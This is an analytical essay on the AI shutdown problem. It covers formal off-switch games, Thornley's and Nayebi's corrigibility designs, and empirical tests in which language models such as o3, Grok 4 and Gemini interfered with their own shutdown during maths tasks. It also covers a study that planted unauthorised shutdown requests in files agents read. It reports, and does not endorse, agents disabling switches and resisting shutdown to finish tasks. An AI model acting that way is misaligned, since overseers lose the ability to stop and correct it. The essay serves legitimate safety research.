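Waiting is worth 8 more because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. The robot has no motive to resist shutdown, because a human who reaches for the switch has shown it that the action would do harm. Utility indifference, by contrast, makes the agent ignore whether the switch is pressed.

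Valuing shutdown at zero is neutral in this game only if switching the robot off leaves the human no worse off than before. If the robot is driving the car towards the bend and shutdown would leave the human worse off by 20, the human switches it off only when U is below −20. Waiting is then worth 12, and its advantage over acting falls from 8 to 2. A robot that overestimated the harm from shutdown would have less reason to allow it.

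The advantage also depends on the human being fairly rational. In the example with U between −40 and 60, if the human makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, whatever U is, waiting is worth 18 − 26e, and the robot does better to act at once when e is above about 31 per cent. As the robot learns more about U, a lower error rate is enough to make acting at once better. Once it is sure that U lies between 10 and 60, acting is worth 35 and waiting for a human who errs 1 per cent of the time is worth 34.65, so the robot bypasses the switch. A designer could keep the robot uncertain to prevent this, but according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. In the first example, even with a human who never errs, waiting stops being worthwhile if each question takes up more than 8 units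 of the human's time.

The human in this game also knows everything relevant about the action. Garber and colleagues studied a version in which neither side sees everything, and found that even a robot that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown when both play optimally. For example, suppose the action's value is the sum of two parts. The robot sees only the first part, which is 30, 0 or −30 with equal probability. The human sees only the second, which is 20 or −20 with equal probability, and they can't talk to each other.

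If the robot's part is 30, the action is good whatever the human has seen, since the total is 50 or 10. If the robot waits both then and when its part is 0, a human who sees −20 can't tell the two cases apart. The total averages −5 across them, so the human switches the robot off and sometimes loses an action worth 10. The best joint plan is for the robot to act without asking at 30, wait at 0 and switch itself off at −30. That plan is worth 13.3 on average, compared with 11.7 if the robot also waits at 30. Under the best plan, a perfectly aligned robot bypasses the off switch a third of the time. Garber and colleagues found that limited communication between the two sides can make the robot defer less often.

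A more basic objection is that the robot may be wrong about how its uncertainty relates to what the human wants. Carey gives a robot a choice between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error makes the robot value the risky option at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever the human says, because it expects at least 2 from it. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No instructions can make up for that, because no other outcome is worth more than 2.

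Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it chooses the other one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid receiving the command by taking a particular route, the faulty robot takes that route, and the expected value is negative again. Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally on one small module that people can check rigorously. AUP's zero rule is also simple enough to check, and it doesn't depend on the task reward being right, although the penalty does depend on the agent's predictions.

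### Having no preference about when shutdown comes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. A coffee robot trained this way prefers five cups in five steps to four cups in five steps, but has no preference between five cups in five steps and ten cups in ten.

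Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a shorter run and a longer one, adding one cup to the longer run makes the agent prefer it, which is why a gain of 1 per cent was enough to sway Holtman's agent. An agent that lacks a preference between the two still lacks one even with the extra cup, so small changes to the longer run don't give it a reason to delay shutdown.

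When the agent doesn't know how long it will run, the idea is that it also compares its options separately for each length and gives no weight to making one length more likely than another. Suppose a robot that leaves its switch alone has an even chance of running for five steps or ten. If it uses one step to cut the switch's wire, the chance of a short run falls to 5 per cent.

| | Cups in a five-step run | Cups in a ten-step run | Average over both |
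|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Cut the wire | 4 | 9 | 8.75 |

A robot that maximises its expected number of cups cuts the wire. A robot that compares the options separately at each length leaves the switch alone, because cutting the wire would get it fewer cups at either length. This removes the motive to resist without assigning any value to being off, so the designers don't have to choose a zero point or calculate a compensating reward. It works only if interfering with the switch leaves the robot with fewer cups at a given length. If the switch's parts gave the robot an extra cup at both lengths, it would take the switch apart, as in Carey's example.

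Thornley's training method is called DReST, for discounted reward for same-length trajectories. The agent plays the same small environment several times in a row without remembering the earlier rounds, and in each round it can choose how long to run. Its reward in round i is

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m},$$

where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of lengths available, and n is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and isn't AUP's penalty weight.

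With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that collects every coin it can gets a reward of 1 in the first round. In the second round it gets about 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. It can't remember what it did before, so the best it can do is choose between the lengths at random. Dividing by m keeps a long run from earning a higher reward just because it offers more coins, but the agent still gains by collecting as many as it can at whichever length it chooses. Thornley and his colleagues trained simple agents with this reward in gridworlds, and the agents learned both to choose lengths at random and to collect as many coins as they could.

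Choosing lengths at random suggests that the agent lacks a preference between them, but it doesn't establish that the agent would refuse to give something up for a longer run. That conclusion also requires assuming that the agent uses the length-by-length comparison to handle uncertainty.

The comparison also makes the robot less useful. A robot that gives no weight to the chance of running longer won't spend a step recharging its battery if that means one fewer cup for every possible length of run. As with AUP, the designers would have to treat routine maintenance separately or leave it to people.

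## A design that protects the switch directly: Nayebi's corrigible agent

AUP protects an off switch indirectly, by treating the agent's own loss of abilities as an impact. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) describes an agent that also scores whether people can still switch it off, and gives that score more weight than its task. He claims that the agent meets all five criteria of Soares and colleagues. The paper first appeared in July 2025, and the revised version published in workshop proceedings in February 2026 includes changes to how the design treats shutdown.

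### The no-go proposition

Nayebi begins with a negative result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. The setting is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state and acts on its beliefs about the rest. It has three special features:

1. An action called OFF takes the agent to a null state that it can never leave, where the reward is 0 forever.
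2. An action called REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, which is more than twice the largest genuine reward.
3. Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

According to Proposition 1, no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria across every problem of this kind. The proof has one part for each feature. OFF is worth 0, so an agent with better prospects won't choose it. REWIRE is worth r̄/(1 − γ), which is more than any honest plan is worth. For example, if γ = 0.9, the largest genuine reward is 1 and r̄ = 3, REWIRE is worth 30 and an honest plan is worth at most 10. If a reward of r̄/2 lies behind a catastrophic state, the agent will go through that state to get it.

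Only the first part depends on the null state's reward being zero. If the null state gave a reward of 2 per step, OFF would be worth about 18, and an agent that couldn't rewire itself would shut down without anyone asking. That breaks the third criterion, which forbids an incentive for self-shutdown. A designer could make the live rewards negative once someone presses the button. OFF would then be the best response to a press, but the agent would have a reason to prevent the press. Changing the null state's reward relative to the live rewards only changes which criterion fails, as Soares and colleagues had found with a fixed utility for shutting down.

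The second part works for any off-state reward below r̄. It instead assumes that the agent values a future by the rewards it would receive after rewiring. A coffee robot that judged the rewired future by how many cups it would deliver there would have no reason to rewire itself. The second part also undermines the third, because in the example the reward behind the catastrophic state is worth at most 15, so an agent that could get 30 by rewiring itself would not enter that state.

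The proof therefore relies mostly on REWIRE, but the game in which Nayebi proves his positive results has no such action. His agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five utilities. He argues that the proposition does not apply to it because the safety terms always outweigh the task. But this agent would have as much reason as any other to take an action that replaced the whole sum with a constant more than twice its maximum. The revised version penalises changes to the agent's utilities and weights, but as the proof treats REWIRE, it would replace that penalty too.

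### Being off as part of the state

The positive results use Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, adapted so that the agent also sends a message before it moves. The agent can again disable the switch and act (a), wait for the human to reply ON or OFF (w(a)), or switch itself off. The human's payoff is u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't, where S is the true state. Both payoffs lie between −B and B, and both depend on S, so being off has no fixed value.

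In the revised version, each state has two parts:

$$S = (S_{\text{env}}, q), \qquad q \in \{\text{ON}, \text{OFF}\}.$$

The first part describes the world, and q records whether the agent is on. The off states are all those with q = OFF. Once the agent is off, it stays off, but the world continues to change, so u_o can count coffee that arrives after the robot is off.

Nayebi then defines a score for the switch:

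$$u^{(\text{sd})}(S) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if waiting and getting the reply OFF leads to an off state},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

The split between world and agent is essential here. The July version had no q and defined the off region as every state that could follow a self-shutdown or an OFF reply. If the human replied OFF and the robot carried on, the resulting state was still in the off region, so every switch counted as working.

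Under the revised definition, an agent that is already off also scores 1, because a further OFF reply leaves it off. Shutdown therefore does not lower this score, whereas under the zero rule it lowers the score as much as possible.

### Symbolic inaction and the belief-based penalty

To measure an action's impact, the agent compares its effects with those of "symbolic inaction", written a_∅. In AUP the null action is a move the agent can make. In Nayebi's one-round game the agent can't choose a_∅, which exists only as a term in the calculation. (The version with several rounds allows designers to add a real null action.)

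The agent doesn't know the true state, so it has a belief b, which gives each state a probability. In the July version, symbolic inaction left the world exactly as it was. A vase on a conveyor belt would have stayed still in the baseline, so the agent would have been responsible for the belt's movement. The revised version adopts the stepwise inaction baseline, under which the belt keeps moving:

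$$b_\varnothing(S') = \sum_S P_\varnothing(S' \mid S)\, b(S).$$

P_∅ gives the probability of each next state S′ if the agent does nothing. Let b′ be the agent's belief after its move and the human's reply. With k auxiliary rewards u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ᵏ⁾, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b_\varnothing}[u^{(i)}(S)] - \mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}[u^{(i)}(S)]\Bigr|.$$

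If the agent is 90 per cent sure that the switch works and then breaks it, the expected score for the switch falls from 0.9 to 0.

This formula compares expected rewards in the next state, so despite its name it doesn't measure attainable utility. The original AUP penalty compares optimal Q-values, which depend on what the agent could do later. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 in the workshop and 0 elsewhere, and a robot in the corridor locks the workshop door and destroys the key. AUP penalizes this because the robot can no longer get in. The belief-based penalty is zero because the robot would be in the corridor at the next step either way.

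The choice of auxiliaries can restore some foresight. Nayebi suggests an auxiliary that measures the highest probability, over everything people and their surroundings might do, that the agent enters an off state within k steps while it does nothing (this k is separate from the number of auxiliaries). This is an attainable utility, but it measures how well the people around the agent can achieve the goal of shutting it down.

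Nayebi sets k = 1 "for maximum stringency", which detects an agent that delays a person standing at the switch. But if the person is three steps away, the auxiliary is already 0 because they can't reach the switch in one step, and it stays at 0 if the agent bricks up the switch. With k = 5, bricking up the switch would lower the auxiliary from 1 to 0, but briefly delaying a person at the switch would no longer lower it.

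Nayebi's score measures people's power over the switch, which changes several of the earlier results. AUP's penalty for disabling a switch is pV, so it almost disappears if the agent expects nobody to press. Disabling a working switch lowers Nayebi's score from 1 to 0, however unlikely a press is. Under AUP, an agent could also replace a person's decision with a coin toss that had the same chance of shutting it down. By Nayebi's measure, that switch no longer works, because an OFF reply wouldn't reliably turn the agent off.

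The penalty still discourages repairs. Restoring a broken switch raises the score from 0 to 1, and because the penalty uses absolute differences, it is as large for this repair as for breaking a working switch. AUP has to penalize gains because surviving is a gain for the agent. In Nayebi's score, a disabled switch is a loss for people, so a penalty on losses alone would protect the switch and still let the agent repair it.

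### Five utilities and one small case

The agent adds up five utilities:

- U₁, deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without asking or for switching itself off.
- U₂, switch access: minus the change in the expected score u⁽ˢᵈ⁾, compared with inaction.
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true of the state and its own observations, −1 otherwise.
- U₄, low impact: minus the belief-based penalty.
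- U₅, the task: u_a if the action goes ahead, u_o if it doesn't.

Each has a weight, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The weights must also satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where |c_min| is the smallest non-zero penalty that U₄ can give. In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi objected to earlier penalty schemes on the ground that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The bound B prevents this, much as Turner did in 2018 by keeping task utility between 0 and 1.

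Theorem 1 states that, under these conditions, every optimal policy waits whenever it can, does not change the chance that the switch works, never lies and has an impact penalty of zero. Within those limits, it does as well as possible on the task.

Suppose a robot's task is to fetch a parcel, with B = 1. The human's payoff is 1 if the robot fetches it and −1 if not. The two auxiliaries are whether a person can shut the robot down and whether the floor is dry. If the robot is certain about both, the smallest non-zero penalty is 0.5. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy every condition, because 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4.

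| Robot's choice | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | U₄ | U₅ | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and fetch the parcel | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −12.5 |
| Switch itself off | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Ask, and lie to get approval | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Ask truthfully, and be refused | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 15 |

The robot asks truthfully even if it is certain that the human will refuse. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, it does this whether or not the human is rational, because U₁ rewards it for waiting.

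In Garber and colleagues' example, the best plan has a value of 13.3, and the robot sometimes bypasses the switch. If that robot always waited and said nothing, the value would be 10. Nayebi's agent also always waits, but it can tell the human what it has seen. The human can then make the right decision every time, so the value is again 13.3.

### What the one-round proof leaves out

Theorem 1 follows mainly from U₁, which rewards the required behaviour directly. U₂, the term that protects the switch, has no effect in the proof. Its weight α₂ doesn't appear in any of the three conditions because the proof assumes that waiting never affects the switch. This assumption can fail when the human approves an action. If the human lets a robot move a cabinet and the cabinet ends up blocking the switch, U₂ falls to −1 even though the robot asked first.

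The proof also requires the agent to know the state of the switch. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the switch works, and the operator approves actions only after testing the switch. Approval raises the agent's confidence to 100 per cent, so U₂ is −0.1 even though nothing has happened to the switch. A larger α₁ would repair the proof, and adding half of α₂ to the right-hand side of the first condition is enough. In the example, this means an α₁ above 13.

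A more serious problem with U₄ is that the proof assumes some truthful message always brings the impact penalty to zero, but an approved task may itself change one of the auxiliaries. Suppose the robot's job is to mop the floor, with the same payoffs and weights as before. If the human approves, the floor gets wet, U₄ is −0.5 and the total is 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5. If the human refuses and switches the robot off, the total is 15. The robot therefore has a reason to choose whichever true statements are most likely to get it switched off, which the third criterion forbids. The condition on α₄ guarantees this result for any task that changes an auxiliary when shutdown wouldn't. Designers could remove the floor from the auxiliaries, but then U₄ wouldn't discourage the robot from flooding it.

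Uncertainty also makes α₄ hard to set. An action with one chance in a thousand of disabling the switch changes U₄ by only 0.0005, so α₄ would have to be above 4,000. The revised version suggests rounding each penalty up to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, an α₄ above 20 is enough, but then even a tiny change in the agent's beliefs incurs the full 0.1 penalty. Turner's worry about noise in the agent's model applies here too.

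Nayebi separates corrigibility from benefit. If acting is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1 and the human carelessly approves everything, a fully corrigible agent produces −2. An agent that disables its switch and does something useful can be beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt. The human must switch the agent off whenever shutdown has the higher expected value given what they know, and shutting down at the start must be worth at least 0 to the human on average. The second condition restores the earlier lower limit of zero, which the agent driving towards a bend would not meet.

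### Several rounds and successors

In the longer game, the agent chooses moves over T rounds, and either side can end the run by choosing OFF. Shutdown on request is therefore a rule of the game and does not depend on the agent's utilities. Acting without approval counts as a failure in every round, so an agent that steered a car ten times a second would have to ask permission each time.

One move, "spawn", starts another agent. The hidden state lists the agents that are running, and each new one must be corrigible too. Nayebi ensures this by defining spawn so that every new agent inherits the five utilities. This covers copies of a program started through an official command. But Armstrong's robot could build its helper from nearby materials with ordinary movements, and nothing would pass the utilities on to it. People would still have to approve each movement, but they might not realise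 what the robot was building.

Nayebi also considers control that people lose gradually. A meter, L_t, starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they have lost control entirely, and each action adds an amount that reflects its risk. If the agent never makes a move that is riskier on average than doing nothing, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most

$$e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}.$$

For λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, this limit is 0.996, so it is nearly empty as a guarantee.

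Inheritance fails if an attacker rewrites the agent. Proposition 4 shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem: no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop. For any program, one can build an agent that idles while running it and violates corrigibility only if the program stops. Deciding whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility would therefore decide whether the program stops. The result doesn't rule out verifying a particular agent, especially a simple one.

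Nayebi claims that a randomised test can efficiently decide whether an agent is safe over a limited number of steps. Under Proposition 5, an agent is safe if its chance of a violation within that period is exactly zero. But the test in the July version's proof runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass. Even without the noise that the test adds for privacy, an auditor would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation that happens once in a thousand runs.

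### When the utilities are learned

So far the agent has had the correct utilities and planned perfectly. Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned weighted sum, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. The chance that the agent acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty is then at most

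$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right).$$

Each Δ is a margin by which the weights satisfy one of the three conditions. In the parcel example the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, on a scale that runs from −29 to 17, the chance of failure is at most 16 per cent. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because it would magnify mistakes in the five utilities by ten as well.

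The abstract describes the learned utilities as accurate to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history. Mean-squared error is an average, so it can be low even when a learned utility is badly wrong in rare situations. Attempts to shut the agent down may be among the rarest situations in its training.

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, but only for an agent that cares very little about the future. Asking for approval now might change every later reward, so the proof allows for the worst and requires each margin to exceed

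$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\bigr).$$

With the parcel weights, γ would have to be below about 0.0085. No choice of weights works unless γ is below 1/9, because α₁, α₂ and α₃ have to stay above α₄, so the sum in brackets is always more than four times α₄, while Δ₃ is never more than α₄. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3, which he gets by raising α₄ until its margin is large enough, but the other three weights then have to rise too. He proposes clipping rewards when γ is too high, but the limit of 1/9 applies even if the task reward is clipped to zero. Below that limit, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1/81 of its value, whereas Turner and colleagues ran their AUP experiments at γ = 0.996. An agent with a higher γ might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

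The permitted error also shrinks quickly as the number of rounds grows. Because the agent discounts later rounds so heavily, a plan can contain serious mistakes there and still score close to the best plan. To allow for this, the limit on the chance of failure includes the factor

$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

This is more than 387 million when γ is below 1/9 and there are ten rounds. With no errors, the chance of failure is zero for any number of rounds.

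The theorem's guarantee of benefit to people is weaker still. It requires the human's expected payoff to be at least B in every round where the agent behaves safely. No payoff can exceed B, so each of those rounds would have to go as well as possible, and even then the permitted error is zero. The condition is this strict because the theorem compares the agent's work with a shutdown that might be worth as much as B per round. If the human's payoff after shutdown were fixed at zero, the same reasoning would guarantee a benefit for any positive payoff, provided the errors were small enough.

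Nayebi's claims for the design changed between versions. In July 2025 Nayebi called it the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested how to build each utility into a large language model, for example by basing deference on the probability that the model stops writing. In November Nayebi instead called it the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The restriction to that game matters because Holtman had already published proofs about corrigibility in a different model. In the workshop version, Nayebi adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and leaves to future work how an agent could learn the five utilities well enough.

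## From optimal planners to trained agents

Nayebi's theorems allow for mistakes in what an agent has learned, but they still assume that it plans with explicit utilities. Most of the AUP results also assume that the agent knows its objective exactly, predicts the consequences of each action and picks the best one. A trained neural network need not work this way. Training adjusts its behaviour gradually, and nobody writes an objective into it directly.

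### What a reward does during training

Turner has since added a warning to the top of his 2018 post, saying that it treats reward functions as a way of specifying goals, which he now considers a misconception. He argues that in many cases a reward is more like a learning rate for one piece of training data, because it determines how strongly an experience changes the network.

The simplest policy-gradient method, a common way of training networks by reinforcement, illustrates the point. After the agent takes action a in state s, the training program changes the network's parameters θ by

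$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s, η is the learning rate, and G is the total reward that followed. A positive G makes the agent more likely to take a in s and in states that the network represents similarly, while a negative G makes it less likely to. When training ends, the program stops computing rewards and only the network remains.

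In the three-square corridor, the agent weighs the penalty for disabling the switch before it acts. When a network is trained, the training program calculates the penalty only after the agent has acted, so the penalty has no effect on what the agent learns about an action it never tries. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling its switch in each of 6,000 training episodes, there is a 55 per cent chance that it never does so. In that case, penalties of 2 and 249 produce the same network.

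If the agent disables the switch during training, the penalty makes it less likely to do so again in similar situations. But the agent might learn only to avoid a particular red button, even though the designers wanted it to leave people in control of its power supply.

Turner's warning also weakens the case for expecting resistance to shutdown. The coffee robot cuts the wire because it maximises the total number of cups it will ever bring. A network trained with a reward for each cup might have learned only to carry cups, without ever considering the wire.

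Turner had already said on AXRP in 2021 that AUP doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the objective its designers intended.

### AUP on larger networks

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues trained neural networks with an AUP penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The agent moves around a grid of cells that live or die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. It earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns, so the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

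The game was so large that learning Q-values for the random rewards of the 2019 experiments would have taken far too much data. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used its observations to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation, here to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The researchers trained another network for a million steps to learn the Q-values for this reward, then kept it fixed while the agent trained for 3.9 million steps with an unscaled AUP penalty, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

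| Task | Reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |

One auxiliary reward worked well, but more than two worked poorly, which surprised the researchers. When they raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. The scores in the table come from levels the agents had trained on. In a separate test with a new level for every episode, the penalty still reduced side effects.

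None of these tasks had an off switch, so the experiments don't show how such an agent would treat one. But they do point to a problem with using the zero rule in a trained system, where a network estimates the auxiliary Q-values. The network learns that being off is worth zero only if its training includes shutdowns and the program stops counting reward there. If the agent first faces a shutdown after the network has stopped learning, the estimate could be far from zero and the penalty correspondingly wrong.

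### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to predict how a trained agent would treat shutdown. They assume that the agent learns a goal at random from the training-compatible set, which contains every reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal. The learned goal need not be the training reward.

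Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The training did not include the off state, and the agent can't get back to any state that it did include. Its experience therefore says nothing about the rewards of the states ahead, and anyone could shuffle those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal. The argument runs as follows:

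1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal under one of these goals.
2. The off state gives its reward only once. Another state can give its reward many times if the agent can keep returning to it. If shutting down is still better, the off state must have the higher reward of the two.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher one again and again by staying on, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
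4. If there are n such states, each swap produces a different goal. For every goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour staying on.

So the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. The last step uses a theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which requires only that changing an agent's rewards in this way can change its choice.

A state counts towards n only if its discounted number of visits is above 1:

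$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t = s)\right] > 1.$$

With γ = 0.9, a room that the agent can enter at the next step and never leave has a count of 10. If the room takes thirty steps to reach, the count is about 0.47, so it doesn't qualify. A higher discount factor lets more distant states qualify and raises the share of goals that favour staying on.

The result depends heavily on how the off state is valued. In the power-seeking theorems, a terminal state gives its reward at every step. Here it gives its reward once and then nothing, which is close to the zero rule. In the earlier example with nine cells, γ = 0.9 and a random reward for being off, shutting down was best for one goal in ten. If the off state gives its reward only once, that reward must be more than ten times the best cell's for shutting down to be best, which is true for one goal in ten billion.

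Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If the draws in this example were between −1 and 0, the agent would prefer to shut down under about 65 per cent of the goals, because staying on would mean a loss at every step.

They present this result under simplifying assumptions, which they want later work to relax. The theorem also applies to an agent trained with an AUP penalty, since the penalty doesn't determine the rewards of states that training never reached. But it doesn't cover an agent that experienced the off state during training, so designers could avoid its conclusion by including shutdowns in training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds that arguments of this kind predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which current shutdown tests don't offer.

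### The maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, began publishing shutdown tests on language models in 2025. They asked each model to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems.

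*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

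*Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a higher peak of 97 per cent under explicit instructions not to interfere. The position of the instruction may explain some of the difference. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that models resisted more often when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model.

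None of this shows how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use. In one benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common misaligned motives, at roughly 16 per cent. *The Law of Stop* warns that no real-world base rates exist. David Thorstad, who wrote *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the Palisade study covers a single task in which no one is harmed. He also thinks the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

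### Staying on or finishing the task

Frank Landymore's Futurism article, *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"*, presents the results as a possible sign of self-preservation, but also quotes Palisade as having no robust explanation for them. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports an attempt by Google DeepMind's interpretability team to find an explanation. The team ran a similar maths test on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times under each condition.

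| Condition | Gemini allowed shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because the team counted a run as non-compliant if the model took any other action, even just looking around before it complied. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. When Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning referred to finishing the task or saving its progress. It also often included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89 per cent of the much smaller number with one.

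Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the models' resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive did, though the team didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. It also found that its clarified instructions worked better than Palisade's. Palisade's researchers largely agree that the models resist so that they can finish their task.

The result is still relevant to the off-switch argument under that explanation, because the coffee robot has no survival drive either and protects itself only to keep fetching coffee. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that the models were following exactly this reasoning and would apply it more widely as they became more capable. Another replied that a goal the user has just set differs in an important way from one that a model carries between situations. If the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt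 can also tell the model to put shutdown ahead of that goal.

I think the second commenter is right about what these experiments show. 

Changes of wording alone raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent, so the model probably had no strong goal beyond what the prompt supplied. But a model that will interfere with its own shutdown to finish a maths quiz is still a problem when the user forgets to prohibit it.

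Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a physical test, published in February 2026, in which a language model controlled a robot dog assigned to patrol a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Telling it to allow shutdown made this less common but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

### Requests that the agent can verify

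A model might also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, let agents ask for a check of the request's digital signature. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents working on programming tasks, then noted whether each model stopped, postponed, refused or asked for the check.

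Over 63,000 tests of seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with developers. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check and, separately, hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

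| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
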